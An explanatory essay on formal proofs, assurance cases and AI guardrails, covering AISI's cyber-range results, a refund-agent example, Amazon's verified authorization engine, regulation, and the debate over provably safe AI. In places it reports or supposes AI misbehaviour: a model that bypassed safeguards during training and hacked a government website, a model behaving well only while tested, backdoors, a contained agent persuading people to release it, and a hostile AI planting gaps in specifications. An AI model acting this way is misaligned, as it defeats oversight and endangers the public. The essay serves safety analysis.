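In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also built a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building this network and expected no model released in 2026 to break it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken it in every run they completed, the newer one at a median cost of $168.

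The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models had their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

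The shop's most vulnerable claim is that attacks are unprofitable. In the earlier example, an attacker spent $2,000 finding a wording that produced false confirmations, and lost money because the shop noticed after ten refunds. If a model could do the same search for $168, a figure taken from a quite different task only to show scale, ten refunds would bring in $540.40, for a profit of about $372, even though the guardrail would still enforce every rule its proof covers. The attacker would break even on the fourth refund instead of the 38th, so the shop would have to notice after three to keep the attack unprofitable.

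A shop can leave a margin for such progress, but estimates of how long a margin will last have been poor. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models improved faster than that too. A threefold margin would last nearly 13 months at the first rate and about seven and a half months at the second.

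Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag the frontier by four to six months. A shop that follows such results therefore has a few months to prepare before attackers can run a model similar to today's frontier models without its developer's safeguards.

An assumption can also fail without anyone attacking the shop. Suppose the guardrail signs each approved payment, and the payment service rejects anything unsigned. The signature is secure only as long as nobody can quickly solve a certain mathematical problem. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency called discoveries by AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*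 reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption as soon as possible, and that the NCSC's head gave January 2031 as the target date. Anyone who learned to forge the shop's signature could send payments that never passed through the guardrail, even though Lean would still accept the guardrail's proof.

### More actions and larger ones

An error rate that the shop can accept at 500 refunds a day may be too high at 5,000. At the current 500, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 18 wrongful refunds a year. Suppose the shop will accept up to 100 a year. If its refund volume doubles every six months, it will reach that limit in about 15 months, even if the guardrail's error rate stays the same.

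The proof itself may encourage this growth. Byron Cook of Amazon told The Cognitive Revolution that "every safety technology just allows us to push even harder", much as people drive faster in safer cars. He gave the example of a former employer that ran device drivers (programs that control hardware) outside the core of the operating system, where a faulty driver could do less damage. Some games ran slowly as a result, so the company moved the drivers back into the core and lost the protection.

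Cook observed this but didn't measure it, though it's easy to see how it would happen in a shop. If a new guardrail cuts wrongful payments to a tenth, a manager may feel safe letting the agent handle twenty times as much money, and expected losses will then double. The manager may be right to accept that, because the extra work has value. But the decision should be deliberate, and having a proof doesn't justify it unless the original case allowed for the larger sums.

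### How Amazon's standard rose

The risk people accept can also fall, as Amazon's experience with access policies shows. AWS customers write policies that determine who may use which data and services. In 2014, customers liked the policy language's flexibility but couldn't tell whether they had written their policies correctly. Amazon therefore defined the meaning of policies in formal logic and built tools, such as IAM Access Analyzer, that use this definition to answer questions about a customer's policies.

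Customers then asked how they could know that Amazon itself followed that meaning. Whenever someone uses AWS, a program called the policy interpreter reads the relevant policies and decides whether to allow the request. An analysis of what a policy means is of little use if the interpreter reads it differently. Cook says Amazon responded by proving that the interpreter follows the same definition.

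Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues give a different reason for the proof in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. The engine had been in use for about a decade, and its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that complex changes wouldn't disrupt existing customers. In 2019 they decided that testing and code review no longer gave enough assurance. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, a level of evidence that had once been adequate became inadequate without any reported disaster.

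The project took four years. The team wrote a formal specification of what the old engine did and proved 52 facts about it, including that a rule denying access always overrides rules that allow it. They then wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met the specification. A custom compiler turned the Dafny code into readable Java so the old engine's operators could review it.

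During 2023, the new engine ran alongside the old one on real requests, but its answers had no effect. The team began with 0.1% of the samples and gradually increased the share to 100%. The comparison exposed cases where the specification had missed subtleties of the old engine. The team needed eight versions to get the two engines to agree on all $10^{15}$ samples, and the new engine took over in early 2024.

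Even that enormous test leaves room for error at Amazon's scale. If the samples were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below 3 in $10^{15}$. The engine handles about a billion requests a second, so this bound still allows

$$\frac{3}{10^{15}} \times 10^9 = 3 \times 10^{-6} \text{ disagreements per second},$$

or one roughly every four days. The proof doesn't remove this doubt, because it relates the new engine to the specification and not to the old engine. The project also aimed to preserve existing behaviour, so any poor design decision in the old engine would have survived.

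### When leaving out a proof becomes careless

Courts have long dealt with precautions that become cheap. In *The T. J. Hooper*, a US appeal decision of 1932, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a reliable radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most other tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a radio was an inexpensive way to avoid the danger. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the general idea as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

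$$\text{cost of the precaution} < \text{probability of the harm} \times \text{size of the harm}.$$

In the previous section's airline example, the machine-checked proof cost an extra $900,000 a year and prevented about $110,000 of harm, so by Hand's test the airline could reasonably leave it out. If AI reduced the cost of the proof to $50,000, leaving it out would be negligent, even though the risk to passengers hadn't changed. Courts use the test only as a guide, and it's uncertain how one would treat a missing proof. But a company that decided against a proof in 2025 because of its price should check the price again.

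### What the statutes require

Under Article 8 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which avoids fixing a technical standard that would soon be out of date. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life, with regular reviews, and to reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set beforehand. These articles don't require mathematical proof, although a proof could serve as evidence.

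The words "generally acknowledged" probably mean that the legal standard will lag behind research. A method that one laboratory demonstrated last month is part of the state of the art, but few people would call it generally acknowledged. Providers would normally look to official technical standards for something more definite, but those are late. According to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The risk-management duties for the first group are unchanged, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

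The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the Act's start date for such systems only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities will use are treated separately. This rule is convenient for companies, but a guardrail can become less adequate even when the design stays the same. A company could leave a credit-scoring agent untouched for years and stay outside the rules, while attackers improved and the number of decisions grew.

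An ordinary refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, but the shop still has to tell Davis that she is dealing with an AI system. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

In the United States, the relevant state laws apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, so a shop that buys access to one has no duties under them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how the framework takes account of recognised standards and best practice, review it at least once a year, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks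 and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, from 2028. None of these laws requires a mathematical proof. The standard can change through the regular reviews and audits, because each one gives somebody a chance to ask whether last year's evidence is still adequate.

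### Keeping the assurance case current

AISI wrote in August 2024 that as models improve, developers must change both their safeguards and the evidence needed to trust them. A builder can plan for this by writing an assurance case that states the conditions under which it expires. In the sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case.

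The shop could do the same with numbers that someone can check. Its case might assume at most 1,000 refunds a day, no refund above $500, a named version of the model, and attackers who must spend at least $2,000 to find a weakness. An assumption like "the threat is low" would be much less useful, because nobody could tell when it stopped being true.

Software can detect changes inside the shop. The release system can store a fingerprint of the tool list, the formal policy, the database layout and the model version, and block an update until someone has reviewed the claims that depend on whatever changed. Software can't detect that attacks have become cheaper, so the shop has to assign a named person to monitor that.

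When programmers change the guardrail itself, they can follow Amazon's method. For a change that only makes the program faster, Chakarov and colleagues prove the new version against the existing specification. For a new feature, they first prove that the new specification is compatible with the old one. For the shop's store-credit tool, this could mean proving that the guardrail treats every other request $x$ as before:

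$$\text{for all } x:\quad \neg\,\text{UsesCredit}(x) \Rightarrow \text{New}(x) = \text{Old}(x).$$

An engineer would then have to examine only the requests that involve credit, though any mistake in the old rules would carry over.

Sometimes a trivial change breaks a proof. Cook describes how renaming a variable from x to y can turn a three-second check into one that takes 400 seconds or never finishes. A failed recheck therefore doesn't show that the new guardrail is unsafe. For an ordinary update, the shop can keep the old version running while someone repairs the proof.

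The list below applies these methods to the refund agent. Its thresholds are examples, and another shop would choose its own.

| Event | What may no longer hold | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool or permission that can move money, credit or loyalty points | Complete mediation; adequacy of the policy | Extend the policy to the new route and prove it again |
| The refund rules change, or a complaint exposes a case they handle badly | Match between the formal policy and the intended one | Rewrite the rule, prove it again and replay past decisions |
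| Programmers change the guardrail | Link between the theorem and the running program | Prove the new version |
| The order database or login system changes | Truth of the adapter's facts | Repeat the adapter's tests, including tests with missing records |
| The shop switches to a new model | Measured error rates; confidence that the agent won't find another route | Repeat the trials and red-teaming; keep the proof |
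| Someone reports a bug in the compiler, runtime or proof checker | Trusted base | Install the fix, recheck the proof and rerun the tests |
| Experts warn that a signature method is weakening | Trusted base; complete mediation | Replace the method |
| Refunds pass 1,000 a day, or the shop raises the $500 limit | Acceptable residual risk | Recalculate the expected loss and lower the caps if necessary |
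| New evidence suggests that attacks cost far less than $2,000 | The claim that attacks don't pay | Hire a red team with the new tools; set the alarm to sound after fewer refunds |
| A wrongful refund gets through | Unknown until someone investigates | Trace the assumption that failed and search for similar cases |
| The agent takes on work such as credit decisions | Legal duties; acceptable residual risk | Write a new case for the new use |
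| Three months pass without any of these events | Anything that nobody noticed | Review the assumptions about attackers |

Only the first three events always require a new proof about refunds. Most of the others require new tests or a new judgement about risk, which helps a shop that can't keep a proof engineer on staff.

The events also differ in urgency. If someone can forge the guardrail's signature, the shop should stop automatic payments at once and investigate afterwards. A new model can run in shadow mode for as long as the trials take, since the old one still works. The three-month interval is a judgement, but a yearly review looks too slow for assumptions about attackers. AISI expected its hardest test to remain unbroken beyond the end of 2026, but two models broke it before then.

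## Does very capable AI require formal proof?

Some researchers think that misjudgements like AISI's about its hardest test will become disastrous once AI systems can outthink the people who test them, and that only mathematical proof could then justify letting those systems act. Their critics think such proofs are out of reach because they would have to describe both the program and the world.

### The argument for proof

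*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the strongest claim, that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Their plan doesn't depend on an AI having good intentions. AI would discover useful algorithms and write them as programs, each with a proof that it meets a specification. People would keep control of the specifications and of the small program that checks the proofs. Powerful chips would run only programs with valid proofs, and drones and DNA synthesisers would make similar checks before acting. A terrorist group that wanted to release an engineered virus would face checks when it designed the virus, ordered the DNA and launched the drones.

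In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed the framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They argue that tests would be a poor substitute for formal proof. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended. And an attacker could plant a backdoor that testers have no practical way to find unless they know its trigger.

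A proof avoids these problems because nobody has to trust its author. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. Unless the checker has a bug, it will reject every false proof, no matter how many a hostile AI submits.

### The assumption that matters most

Let $\text{Real}(A)$ be the set of everything that could actually happen if the system $A$ runs, $\text{Model}(A)$ the set of everything its world model allows, and $\text{Safe}$ the set of outcomes that the specification accepts. A guarantee about the world then needs

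$$\text{Real}(A) \subseteq \text{Model}(A) \subseteq \text{Safe}.$$

A proof checker can confirm that $\text{Model}(A)$ lies inside $\text{Safe}$, but not that $\text{Real}(A)$ lies inside $\text{Model}(A)$. This second condition, coverage, means that the model includes everything the system could bring about. Tegmark and Omohundro largely assert coverage, writing that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They do list one part of it as an open problem, namely how to bound the errors that arise when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. Hardly anyone disputes that proofs are easy to check, so Tegmark and Omohundro's conclusion depends mainly on coverage.

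Dalrymple and colleagues want builders to err on the side of including too much in the model. If nobody can predict what a person will do, the model can allow several reactions, and the proof must then hold for all of them. But a model that allows more reactions is harder to fit inside $\text{Safe}$. If it lets people react to a chatbot's messages in any way, it includes somebody who attacks a neighbour after reading "good morning", so no message is provably safe. If the builders exclude strange reactions, the proof may succeed, but a manipulative AI could look for a real person who reacts in one of the excluded ways.

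Tegmark and Omohundro justify the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a capable AI may find. They are right about a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because one could in principle check every state. However, a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ states, or about $10^{2466}$, so a property can hold without anyone being able to find its proof. The theorem also doesn't address coverage, because it applies only to what the axioms describe.

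Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe even if nobody had written down a proof. They object that people would then have no trustworthy reason to believe it was safe, since a clever adversary can manipulate beliefs and fake evidence other than a proof. This is a better argument than the one from Gödel, but it also applies to coverage, because an adversary that can fake test results can also fake the sensor readings and inspection reports that connect a proof to a real machine.

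### The critics' reply

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach and identifies two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Dickson's main objection is that formal proofs cover only some of the ways a system can fail. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Mars missions have historically failed about half the time, and about 20% of the risk comes from software, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

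Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. To prove a new virus harmless, researchers would have to predict what it does inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. The researchers would also need to know the body's initial state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even with a perfect theory of physics, researchers can't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

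A proof may also fail to describe the actual machine. A laboratory might own a DNA synthesiser with a proved design, but the factory could have made a mistake or somebody could have added a backdoor. Dickson argues that guaranteeing the machine matches its design would require continuous, intrusive inspections. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are not near, but still expects formal methods to make code, cars and drones safer.

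Martinez Suñe, a researcher in formal verification, answers that guaranteed safe AI never depended on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can itself set an acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a guarantee can allow for doubts about the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for $n$ steps according to the model, it will meet it in the real world with probability at least

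$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This helps less than it seems to, because the bound falls the longer the system runs. If the system takes one step a second and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the bound is about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year. The system might still be safe all year, but the proof would no longer give a reason to expect that.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a proof has to cover all of them. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model makes those assumptions explicit so other people can challenge them.

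### Containing software and preventing all harm

How much these objections matter depends on what the guarantee covers. A limited guarantee would be that an agent's software can send data or change files only through an approved channel, while an ambitious one would be that the agent never causes serious harm of any kind.

| Objection | Containing an agent's software | Preventing all serious harm |
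|---|---|---|
| A proof describes a model, not the world | Modest: engineers build computers to behave like their specifications, though hidden channels can remain | Severe: people and ecosystems follow no specification |
| The relevant systems are too complex | Modest: the model can leave out biology and psychology | Severe: harm may pass through a person's body or mind |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions | Modest: engineers can restart a computer from a known state | Severe: nobody can do this for a person or an economy |
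| The real machine may differ from the proved one | Serious: somebody must inspect the hardware and secure its supply | Severe: the same problem arises for every machine that matters |
| Nobody can define the harm exactly | Modest: engineers can list the approved channels | Severe: people disagree about what counts as harm |

DNA synthesis illustrates the difference, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose both kinds of target for it. The first is a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, this requires a program that compares sequences but no simulation of the human body. The second is an AI that can verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson's point about simulating cells is a powerful objection to the second target but hardly affects a synthesiser that uses a list. However, a capable AI might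 design a pathogen that isn't on the list.

Containment has a similar gap, because people read what a contained agent writes, and the agent may persuade one of them to let it out. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would specify that an AI won't exploit human psychology, and nobody has a good answer. Another commenter there considers most of the plan immature but thinks the work on software security is worth saving.

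The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. A proved boundary could already prevent some escapes like this, even if nobody could prove anything about the model's intentions.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think people are asking too much of the AI itself. They contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI", in which engineers design a whole system to stay safe even when its AI component misbehaves. They consider it intractable to align an opaque model, meaning to make it reliably do what people want. They would instead treat the model as an untrusted black box behind the kind of guards they recommended in 2024, and add further layers of defence and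 a safe way to fail.

This works best when the system has a definite purpose. The shop knows what its refund agent is for, so it can list the ways it could lose money and decide how much assurance each one needs. The owner of an agent that does anything a person can do at a computer can't make such a list, and may not be able to say in advance what a correct result looks like. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such agents are hard to check.

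Bloomfield and Rushby, like Tegmark and Omohundro, refuse to rely on a model's good behaviour and want protections outside it. The two pairs differ over what those protections have to be. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a second AI as a guard, provided that it works differently from the first and is demonstrably more reliable. Tegmark and Omohundro would presumably object that a sufficiently capable adversary could fool both AIs.

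Bloomfield and Rushby also regard threats to human survival as remote. In October 2025 they wrote that AI was a long way from real intelligence, and they urged governments to focus on systems only a little more powerful than existing ones. After a year of rapid progress, that forecast looks much less likely to hold. But their advice about design doesn't depend on it, and they agree that threats to human survival would require far more assurance than simple tests and a model's built-in protections can provide.

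### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest practical trial of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that would let its outputs through only with a mathematical guarantee. Successful demonstrations would then help build agreement that powerful AI should be used only this way. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

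Much of that plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical applications but let the existing ones finish. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

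In the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann now has the programme building open-source tools that let many AI agents write proofs together, with cybersecurity as the first application.

The claim that proof is the only path also rests on the assumption that everyone who could cause a catastrophe would use proved systems. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard for chips. If attackers can run an open model on ordinary chips, a gatekeeper around somebody else's model won't stop them. Defenders can still prove properties of their own software that hold no matter who attacks it, so ARIA's narrower aim seems sensible.

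ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), narrows the aim further to "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending data to a computer over a connection. ARIA argues that defenders could in principle specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, leaving attackers nothing to find. The call excludes attacks that trick people, exploit a wrongly configured system, compromise a supplier or measure physical signals from a chip. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would not prevent most of the losses.

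Each team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and proves a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the result for a week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the cycle and choosing its next target. ARIA requires the attacks because even a valid proof can rest on a bad specification or false assumptions.

By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set 1 September as the starting date, so a team that began on time would have finished its first cycle in late October. ARIA's programme page doesn't yet list any proofs or red-team findings from these projects. One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 specialists in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The models are useful groundwork, but they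 don't yet provide a guarantee about an AI that runs a supply chain. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### What better theorem provers change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI might soon prove properties of programs far faster and better than people could. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries support this prediction, at least for the property that a program doesn't crash. The call for proposals also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. General-purpose models that are now old produced verified programs from the specification alone for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in a verification system for Rust and 27% in Lean.

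The objection that proofs take too much expert labour is therefore much weaker, especially for proofs about containment, because engineers can already state many of the properties they want. This progress weakens Dickson's critique less than it might seem to, because Dickson accepted from the start that AI would help with theorem proving, but doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived.

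The evidence on modelling and specification is thinner. AI can draft a specification, look for cases where two drafts conflict, and write parts of a world model for experts to review. But a better theorem prover can't detect that a model has left something out. Ammann (2026) says in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

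Using AI to help write specifications also means relying on some of the trust in AI that proofs were supposed to make unnecessary, because a hostile AI could leave a subtle gap in a specification it drafts. Ammann's revised plan leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, people will have to review specifications much more suspiciously, and they will have more to review as AI produces more specifications.

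### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Several of these disputes are factual, namely whether anyone can build a useful model of human behaviour that covers everything relevant, how soon AI will overwhelm weaker defences, and whether an unproved guard can hold against a more capable adversary. Evidence can settle some of them. If ARIA's red teams repeatedly fail to break components that AI helped to prove, the case for proof in software will be much stronger, but if they keep getting in through flawed specifications, Dickson's doubts will apply even to the limited target.

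Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether ensuring human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, and they expect anyone with a different plan to explain how it guarantees success. Dickson looks forward to self-driving cars that save thousands of lives a year, even without proof that they will never crash. Dalrymple and colleagues think limits on risk should ideally come from collective deliberation, and that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should then have to show that their systems meet those limits.

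Suppose everyone agreed that a medical research AI would save a million lives a year but, without a proof, had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people. Expected deaths are 800,000 a year, so a simple count of lives favours using it. Someone who also counts future generations, or who thinks nobody may gamble with everyone's life, would refuse, and no theorem can settle that disagreement.

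For anyone who would refuse, very capable AI does require a proof or other evidence strong enough to rule out a risk that small, which tests can't provide. Nobody can yet write a proof that covers everything such an AI might do to people, so until somebody can, this requirement amounts to a ban on using the AI for that work.
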